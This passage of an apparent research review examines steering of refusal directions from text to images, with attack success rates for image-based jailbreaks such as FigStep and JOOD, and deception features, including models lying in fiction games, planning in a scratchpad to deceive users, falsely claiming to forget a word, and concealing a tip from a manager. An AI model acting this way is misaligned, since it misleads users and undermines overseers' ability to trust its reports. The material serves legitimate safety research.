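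The study's refusal counts are somewhat uncertain. It searches answers for phrases such as "I'm sorry" and "I cannot", and separately uses Llama Guard to judge whether each answer is safe. On HADES, 88.3% of InternVL's steered answers contained a refusal phrase, but Llama Guard rated only 79.8% safe, so at least 8.5% contained a refusal phrase and were still rated unsafe. In some of these, the model may have apologised and then helped. Llama Guard may also have made mistakes, since it can't process images and was given the original harmful instruction instead.

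A refusal direction derived from text can be useful on images even when the model often fails to refuse harmful text. LLaVA 1.5 13B refused only 33 of the 100 harmful instructions, so its direction came from few refusals. MARS still raised the model's refusal rate by 28.1 points on unsafe ViSU images and by 32.1 points on HADES. Ivanova got worse results with directions from Bashkir, where the model also refused few harmful prompts.

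### One direction for every request or one for each

Park, Seo and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Misses Visual Risk*, compared steering a model with a fixed text direction and steering it in a way that depends on the input. They started from LLaVA 1.5 7B's difficulty in recognising harm in pictures. When the model was asked "How can I make the item in the image?", its activations differed little between pictures of ordinary objects and pictures of weapons, and its text tokens attended little to the part of the image that showed the object. Adding a one-sentence description of the picture to the question increased both the attention to the object and the separation between the activations for the two groups.

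Their method, MoRAS, has the model write such a description and uses it to compute a risk score ρ between 0 and 1. It then steers the original request in proportion to the score. Let μ be the average activation when the model answers unsafe text requests, which it normally refuses, and let μₛ be the average for safe ones. The two versions are

fixed direction: x′ = x + ρ (μ − μₛ)

input-dependent direction: x′ = x + ρ (μ − x)

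The fixed and input-dependent directions can differ a great deal on images. Suppose that, along one axis, safe text averages 2, unsafe text averages 10, and a harmful request with a picture has the value −5. At ρ = 1, the fixed direction adds 8 and moves the request to 3, while the input-dependent direction adds 15 and moves it to 10, the unsafe-text average.

The table gives attack success rates for LLaVA 1.5 7B, which are the percentage of harmful requests for which another model judged the attack successful. Lower rates are better. The collections contain harmful questions about pictures (SPA-VL), harmful instructions written inside images (FigStep), written text with harmful illustrations (MM-SafetyBench), blended images (JOOD) and images with small calculated changes (VAA).

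| Steering | SPA-VL | FigStep | MM-SafetyBench | JOOD | VAA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.2 | 59.3 | 40.1 | 51.6 | 43.1 |
| Fixed direction, middle layer | 32.1 | 57.8 | 28.0 | 8.2 | 19.9 |
| Fixed direction, last layer | 26.8 | 8.4 | 11.2 | 9.5 | 27.4 |
| Input-dependent direction, middle layer | 14.0 | 13.4 | 4.7 | 6.9 | 17.8 |
| Input-dependent direction, last layer | 7.6 | 2.8 | 2.6 | 6.4 | 14.3 |

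The fixed direction hardly changed the rate on FigStep in the middle layer but lowered it by more than 40 points on JOOD. Park and colleagues call its gains modest, which fits the FigStep result but not the JOOD one. The input-dependent direction did better in every column. In the middle layer, its advantage was large on the first three collections but only one to two points on the last two.

The input-dependent version is clearly the stronger defence, but it is harder to interpret as evidence that text and images share a mechanism for refusal. When ρ = 1, the formula reduces to x′ = μ, so the average activation from refused text requests replaces the original entirely, including anything specific to the picture. The last layer's activation goes straight to the stage that chooses the next word, so replacing it for the first few words of the answer is close to writing "I'm sorry" for the model.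 That would work whether or not the model handled harmful images and harmful text in the same way.

The fixed direction leaves the image's own contribution in place, so its effects are better evidence about transfer. But even with the fixed direction, MoRAS sets the steering strength partly from a written description of the image. The comparison between the two directions also leaves out safe images. For the complete input-dependent method, Park and colleagues report that accuracy on general image tasks barely changed, while false refusals rose from 4.0% to 7.2% on one set of harmless requests and from 23.4% to 27.7% on another.

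### When image layers separate harm but steering does little

Karamat, Hassan and Chamon (2026), in *Depth-Dependent Safety Geometry in Vision-Language Models*, studied harm directions inside the image encoder of Qwen3-VL 4B, which processes an image before it reaches the language model. They computed the directions from activations on safe and unsafe images and tested whether a direction that separates the two also controls refusal. Because the directions came from images, the experiment doesn't test transfer from text.

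In the later part of the encoder, safe and unsafe images separated clearly along the direction. But steering with or against the direction had almost no effect on how often the model refused unsafe images. It refused 84% of them without steering and between 80% and 84% at every steering strength. Karamat and colleagues conclude that a direction can separate inputs without controlling behaviour.

The results for safe images complicate that conclusion. Without steering, the model refused 32% of them, a high rate because the set consists of difficult cases. The strongest steering lowered the rate to 20% one way and raised it to 66% the other way. Every rate in the experiment is a multiple of 2%, which suggests about 50 images of each kind, but a 46-point range is too wide to be explained by chance alone. The direction seems to affect refusals in borderline cases without changing how the model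 treats clearly unsafe images. The conclusion that it has little control over behaviour would be more accurate if limited to refusals of unsafe images.

Steering in an earlier part of the encoder produced refusal rates from 6% to 96% on unsafe images and from 8% to 88% on safe ones, depending on the intervention. Both rates were very low at one extreme and very high at the other, so the intervention mostly changed how often the model refused anything. At the low extreme, it may have damaged the encoded image so badly that the model could no longer tell what was in it. Karamat and colleagues don't report whether the model could still describe the images correctly.

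They did run another intervention that works as a control, although they present it as a separate test. They multiplied all of the encoder's activations in a group of layers by the same number, which involves no harm direction. In the earlier layers, slightly reducing the activations made the model refuse every image in a set of ordinary web images, none of which it had refused before. Disturbing the encoder can cause refusals by itself, so a rise in refusals after steering in those layers is weak evidence that the direction represents harm.

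### Ordinary concepts and the position of the intervention

Studies of harmless concepts help explain when text directions work on images. In *Line of Sight*, Rajaram, Schwettmann and colleagues (2025) tried to change what LLaVA-NeXT reported seeing by adding vectors at the image positions. Vectors computed from images of a class worked. For example, when the researchers pushed a photograph of hay bales towards "pizza", the model described a picnic. Vectors computed from the class names did no better than random ones.

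The interventions acted in different places, which may explain why this seems to conflict with the results for refusal. Rajaram and colleagues intervened only at the image positions. D'Incà and colleagues measured each request's activation at the last token of the input, after the model had processed the picture. They then applied their text direction at all positions and to the first word of the answer. Their result shows that a text direction can affect the decision to refuse after the model has processed an image, but not that patches of a harmful photograph carry the same harm signal as harmful words.

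The depth of the intervention also matters, because a text feature that becomes active on image patches late in the network may have no effect if the model has stopped using those patches. Rajaram and colleagues found that text and image representations in LLaVA-NeXT became more alike in deeper layers. But when they set all the image positions to zero from about the middle of the network onwards, the model still wrote coherent descriptions. They infer that it had already moved the information it needed to the text positions. This evidence is indirect, since a coherent description can still be wrong. Venhoff and colleagues found their best matches between text features and images at such depths, though in a different model.

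Kachko, Lapid and colleagues (2026), in *Through the LENS*, had more success at the image positions by using clusters of activations. They divided the activations of LLaVA 1.5 and Qwen3-VL into 8,192 clusters per layer, drew 1,000 of these at random, and had a language model name each one from the words and image patches in it. They then moved image activations towards the centre μ of a chosen cluster:

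x′ = (1 − α) x + α μ

This method has the same form as Park and colleagues' input-dependent method. Another language model scored the resulting text from 0 to 2 for how well it expressed the concept and how fluent it was. At an early layer of LLaVA, moving image activations towards clusters made up mostly of image patches gave a median score of 1.307. Moving them towards clusters made up mostly of text worked almost as well, with a median of 1.244. Moving text activations towards image clusters gave 0.921.

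The result is striking because the model could use text activations at image positions even though no cluster at that layer contained a substantial mix of text and image patches. A test of co-activation would have missed this. The median scores are somewhat inflated because Kachko and colleagues took the best of 15 strengths for each cluster, but they chose the strengths for the other methods in the same way.

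The result is only limited evidence about directions found in text, for two reasons. The clusters came from pictures together with their captions, so their text was already about images. And when Kachko and colleagues instead computed difference-of-means directions from written sentences, the score for steering image activations towards image concepts was only 0.094, which agrees with Rajaram and colleagues' findings. Moving an activation most of the way to a realistic state seems to work much better at image positions than adding a difference between texts, perhaps because the sum of an image activation and a text difference resembles neither text nor an image.

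### Single SAE harm features on images

None of the image studies described here clamps a single SAE harm feature found in English text and measures how the model's behaviour on images changes. D'Incà and colleagues used a direction derived from text about harm rather than a single feature. Rajaram and colleagues artificially activated a single water-related SAE feature at the image positions, and the model added a moat to its description of a cannon on dry land. However, their SAE was trained on images as well as text, and the feature is unrelated to harm. The nearest example is the one by Kravets and colleagues, in which a direction for danger found in text changed a model's answer about whether a dog was safe to approach.

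The shift that D'Incà and colleagues found could also affect an SAE feature. Suppose the feature's offset is −3 and a harmless sentence's match with its weights is 1. The feature's strength is then ReLU(1 − 3) = 0. If being a picture adds 4 to the match, a harmless photograph with otherwise similar content gets ReLU(5 − 3) = 2. The feature would then appear to detect harm in every photograph, including harmless ones.

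This would distort interventions as well as activation measurements. Ablating the feature would remove 2 units from the harmless photograph, all of which are there because it is a picture, and any change in the answer could look like evidence that the model relies on a harm feature. Clamping the feature to 5 would add 3 units to the photograph but 5 to the sentence. The researcher can check for this by measuring the feature's strength on randomly coloured images before intervening, and by running the same clamp and ablation on safe photographs with the same requests.

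## Deception features: detection across languages and steering in English

Researchers have tested deception less thoroughly than refusal. They have run lie detectors in several languages and steered deception-related features in English, but none of the main studies includes an intervention in a second language to test whether the model lies more or less. Deception is also harder to define, because a false answer may be a lie, an honest mistake or part of a story the user asked for, while a grader can usually recognise a refusal from the answer alone.

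### Anthropic's deception features

Templeton and colleagues found features in Claude 3 Sonnet for secrecy, manipulation, treacherous turns, and biding one's time while hiding one's strength. The texts that activate them most strongly are about people deceiving each other. For example, the feature for treacherous turns activates on a passage about a bait-and-switch in a company takeover, and the one for biding time on dialogue about waiting for revenge.

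Raising the secrecy feature made the model plan to lie to the user and keep a secret. It wrote this plan in a scratchpad where it reasoned before answering. In another experiment, the user asked Sonnet to forget a word, which it can't do, but by default it claimed that it had. The team found a feature for internal conflicts and dilemmas among those active just before the reply. Raising it made the model repeat the word and explain that it could not forget. Raising a feature for openness and honesty also produced an accurate answer.

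The paper's discussion of deception shows no activations in other languages or on images. Templeton and colleagues warn against inferring intent from the features, because "knowing about lies, being capable of lying, and actually lying in the real world" differ. When users asked Sonnet about itself, features for dangerous AI became active. The team notes that the model may need such a feature just to explain that it is trained to be harmless.

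*The Secret Agenda* (2025) later tested steering on another model, Llama 3.3 70B, in a game where the model lied about which faction it belonged to. Turning features with deception-related labels up or down did not stop the lies. The paper suggests that the automatic labels may be wrong, or that the SAE may not capture the mechanism behind strategic lying. Labels were a poor guide in Sonnet too, where the feature that corrected the false claim about forgetting had a label about dilemmas.

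### An English lie detector in four other languages

The main cross-language result comes from *Rift* (Nyoma, 2026). Nyoma asked Qwen2.5 1.5B questions in English, Russian, Chinese, Spanish and German about capital cities. Nyoma asked directly to get honest answers, and got lies by telling the model to play a fiction game in which the true answer was wrong. Nyoma trained a simple classifier on the English examples, using each activation's similarity to the activations on 48 neutral English prompts. The classifier separated lies from honest answers in all four other languages with an AUC of 1.0.

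An AUC of 1.0 means every lie scored higher than every honest answer in the same language. But a cutoff chosen in English could still miss lies in another language, as with the harm scores in low-resource languages.

The fiction instruction makes the lie prompts longer, so a classifier could have used length to tell them from the honest prompts. Nyoma therefore padded the honest prompts with neutral filler, which raised their average length from 42.8 to 72.9 tokens, the same as the lie prompts. The AUC stayed at 1.0 in every language.

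Padding makes the lie and honest prompts the same length, but every lie prompt still contains an instruction to play a fiction game, and no honest prompt does. A classifier that detects the game would therefore also score 1.0 in all five languages. Nyoma raises this problem for a related test across subjects, but calls the language result the cleanest in the paper. When Nyoma trained on fiction-game lies and tested on lies from a bluffing game, or the reverse, the average AUC within a model family was 0.873. The paper doesn't report a test that changes both the game and the language. A better control would keep the fiction game in the honest prompts but make the true answer correct within the story.

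Other studies give more reason for caution. In one set of 139 lies examined by *The Geometry of Lies* (2026), 125 were denials of knowing something, and checking whether an answer denied knowledge gave an AUC of 0.916 without reading any activations. *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?* (2026) trained detectors of false answers on English data and found that their performance dropped significantly for all four models when tested in other languages, including German, Hindi, Bengali and Urdu. Hallucinations aren't lies, but this result suggests that perfect transfer is more likely a sign of an easy task than a general rule.

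Nyoma tested steering on Qwen in English, but not in Russian, Chinese, Spanish or German. The test used eight facts that the model answered correctly. Nyoma added the average difference between lie and honest activations to honest runs, and the correct word disappeared from all eight answers. Nyoma at first counted these as successes, but the new answers included "Harmony" for Mercury and "Snowfall" for Everest, which are not plausible lies. When Nyoma required a plausible false answer, none of the eight qualified. Subtracting this difference from lying runs did not restore the truth in any of the eight cases.

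Nyoma concludes that deception in these models can be detected but not controlled by steering. Eight facts are too few to establish that, since zero successes out of eight is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 37%. Steering also had a modest effect in a small GPT-2 model that Nyoma had trained to lie when it saw a trigger, raising the average number of correct answers from 7.7 to 10.0 out of 20. In Qwen, however, the English direction had no demonstrated effect on lying, so there was no effect that could transfer to another language.

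### The best positions for detection and for steering

A direction can fail to steer because the researcher computed it at the position best for detection. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (Luikham, 2026) compared the best positions for detection and steering in Llama 3.1 70B. Some prompts told the model to deceive. Others only gave it an incentive to deceive, and a language model then judged whether the answer left out or made up information.

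For this spontaneous deception, a classifier trained on the tokens of the answer was right 93.4% of the time, while one trained on the last token of the prompt was right only 53.0%, where guessing gives 50%. Yet directions computed at the last prompt token worked best for steering. Luikham applied the directions at all tokens, so the comparison is only about where to compute them.

The table shows what happened when Luikham took a direction from one setting and used it in the other. Scores run from 0 (honest) to 100 (deceptive).

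| Source of direction and test prompts | Type of deception | Direction subtracted | Direction added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructed, tested on spontaneous | Making things up | 6.2 → 1.3 | 6.2 → 84.8 |
| Instructed, tested on spontaneous | Leaving things out | 49.7 → 17.4 | 49.7 → 75.5 |
| Spontaneous, tested on instructed | Making things up | 92.8 → 37.8 | 0.0 → 22.4 |
| Spontaneous, tested on instructed | Leaving things out | 80.2 → 40.2 | 1.1 → 80.9 |

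Luikham concludes that directions from instructed deception transfer better than those from spontaneous deception. The results of adding the directions clearly support this for made-up information, but not for omissions, where adding the spontaneous direction raised the score by almost 80 points.

Few of the spontaneous prompts produced fabrications, so Luikham also took the ones that did and counted how many got honest responses after steering. Steering with the instructed direction produced honest responses to 96.6% of them, compared with 86.2% for the spontaneous direction and an average of 35% for six random directions. These percentages are consistent with a sample of only 29 prompts, but the gap between the two deception directions and the random ones is large.

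The choice of direction matters as well as the position. Sadeghi (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, found that in every model tested, the direction that best detected truthfulness was not the one that best steered it. This is another reason to choose a feature or direction by its steering effect in English.

### A test against other deception features

In *Transcoders for Investigating Deception in Language Models*, Lim, Leow and Chia (2026) steered individual transcoder features. A transcoder is similar to an SAE, but it learns to reproduce what one part of a layer computes instead of rebuilding an activation. They gave Qwen3 4B a secret word, told it to keep the word hidden, and then had a user ask for it. They counted any answer that did not reveal the word as deceptive, including polite refusals, so the study is closer to a test of confidentiality than of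 lying.

Lim and colleagues collected 112 features by tracing connections from words such as "hidden" and "confidential" and keeping the features that could flip the answer. Two of the ten most common features, labelled "obscuring information" and "secrets/confidentiality", fed into more of the ten than any others did. The team steered this pair and compared it with all 28 pairs from the other eight.

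| Steering | Intended change | Selected pair | Average of 28 control pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features lowered | Withholds → reveals | 100.0% | 45.8% |
| Features raised | Reveals → withholds | 17.3% | 3.7% |

The controls are strict in one respect, because they also relate to secrecy and had already passed a steering check. They show that the selected pair is more effective than similar features, but not what an equally large disturbance of unrelated features would do. The paper gives p < 0.001 for both comparisons, but ranking one pair against 28 others can't give a p-value below about 0.03.

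The effect of lowering the features is more convincing, because a damaged model is unlikely to print the right string of random characters by accident. The effect of raising them is harder to interpret, because any answer without the secret word counts as deceptive, including gibberish. When the team raised all ten common features, 21% of revealing answers became withholding, but half of the withholding answers became revealing, which is the opposite of what we would expect from the labels.

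### False answers and sensitivity to misleading someone

Even a feature that reliably changes false answers may have nothing to do with misleading anyone. Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, separates several things that a false answer can reflect. A model can prefer the true answer and still give the false one, because most systems pick each token partly at random. In a test with Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B, the models answered yes-or-no questions about an equipment log. Where the sampling settings allowed the false answer at all, about one answer in five was false, even though the models could favour the truth. Shkolnikov therefore measures the preference before sampling:

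q = P(deceptive answer) / [P(deceptive answer) + P(truthful answer)]

If the probabilities are 0.2 and 0.6, q is 0.25 and the model prefers the truth, whatever it happens to print.

A preference for the false answer could still be an ordinary error, so Shkolnikov tested whether misleading someone matters. In the test story, an automated trader acts on a confidential tip, and its manager, Amy, later asks about it. Amy already knows about the tip in one version and knows only what the trader reports in the other. The trader gains nothing from concealment in either version. The table shows how many percentage points higher q was when Amy did not know.

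| Model | Average | Truthful answer is "Yes" | Truthful answer is "No" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 26B | 33 | 59 | 8 |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 13 | 25 | 1 |

Shkolnikov takes this as evidence that a recipient's knowledge affects the preference for concealment. The evidence is fairly good for Gemma but weak for Qwen, where almost all of the effect depends on how the question is phrased. The sentence saying that Amy knows also restates the fact about the tip, which could by itself make the truthful answer more likely. A follow-up on the wording was inconclusive.

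Such an effect also doesn't show that the model came up with the deception. Telling the models to hide the source, rather than giving them only a motive, raised q by 48 points in Gemma and 24 in Qwen. Nyoma's cross-language lies also came from an instruction.

A cross-language test can reuse the comparison. In each language L, the researcher measures

M(L) = q when the recipient doesn't know − q when the recipient knows

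with and without the intervention. These invented figures for German show two ways in which ablating a feature could reduce concealment:

| Run | Recipient doesn't know | Recipient knows | M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Ablated, feature favours false answers in general | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| Ablated, feature responds to the chance to mislead | 0.32 | 0.30 | 0.02 |

To show that a mechanism for misleading people transfers, the researcher would need to find the last pattern in both English and German. Both versions should mention the tip in nearly the same words, and half of the questions should have "No" as the truthful answer, so that a feature that only makes one word more likely isn't mistaken for a feature for deceit. Speakers of each language need to check the questions. In Japanese, for example, the usual word for "yes" can confirm a negative question where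 English speakers would say "no".

### An experiment nobody has reported

The missing experiment would take a feature chosen on English lies and both ablate and amplify it while the model answers in German.

A test of deception in German has to start with facts that the model knows in German, because a model can't lie about something it doesn't know. Knowing a fact in English is not enough. In a controlled training experiment, *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions* (2026) found that only a small fraction of the facts a model had learned in English carried over to Persian. *Fair Fact-Checking* (2026) provides a suitable check, which pairs each true claim with a false one that differs in a single item, such as the name of a city. It then measures what share of the claims a model judges correctly in English are also judged correctly in another language. The researcher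 would keep only facts for which the model accepts the true German claim and rejects the false one under several wordings.

The next step is to find a deception feature in English. It should be more active on lies than on honest mistakes or on honest answers within the same fiction game. An SAE is a reasonable place to look, since *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) found that SAE features detected deception about as well as raw activations in Gemma 2 27B. Before testing whether the feature transfers to other languages, the researcher has to confirm on new English prompts that ablating it makes the model tell the truth and that amplifying it produces plausible lies.

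In German, the researcher would ablate the feature where the model normally lies and amplify it where the model normally tells the truth. Each answer needs one of three labels: true, plausible but false (such as another capital city), or anything else. The last category prevents Nyoma's "Snowfall" problem. Suppose the model lies about 100 facts it knows in German:

| Run | True | Plausible but false | Anything else |
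|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 4 | 92 | 4 |
| Feature ablated, first possible result | 71 | 23 | 6 |
| Feature ablated, second possible result | 7 | 24 | 69 |

Lies fall by almost the same amount in both cases, but only the first result is evidence that the feature supports lying in German, because in the second the ablation has mostly stopped the model from answering. Short answers can be matched against a list of accepted German names, but longer ones need a grader. *Truth Knows No Language* (2025) tested professional translations of a truthfulness benchmark in Basque, Catalan, Galician and Spanish, and found that language-model judges matched human judgments more closely than multiple-choice scores did.

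Amplifying a feature that disrupts the model's memory of capital cities would also produce plausible false answers, so the researcher should repeat the amplified runs with a recipient who already knows the answer. If false answers rise just as much for that recipient, the feature may be damaging recall or favouring falsehoods in general, and the experiment would not show that it helps the model mislead people.
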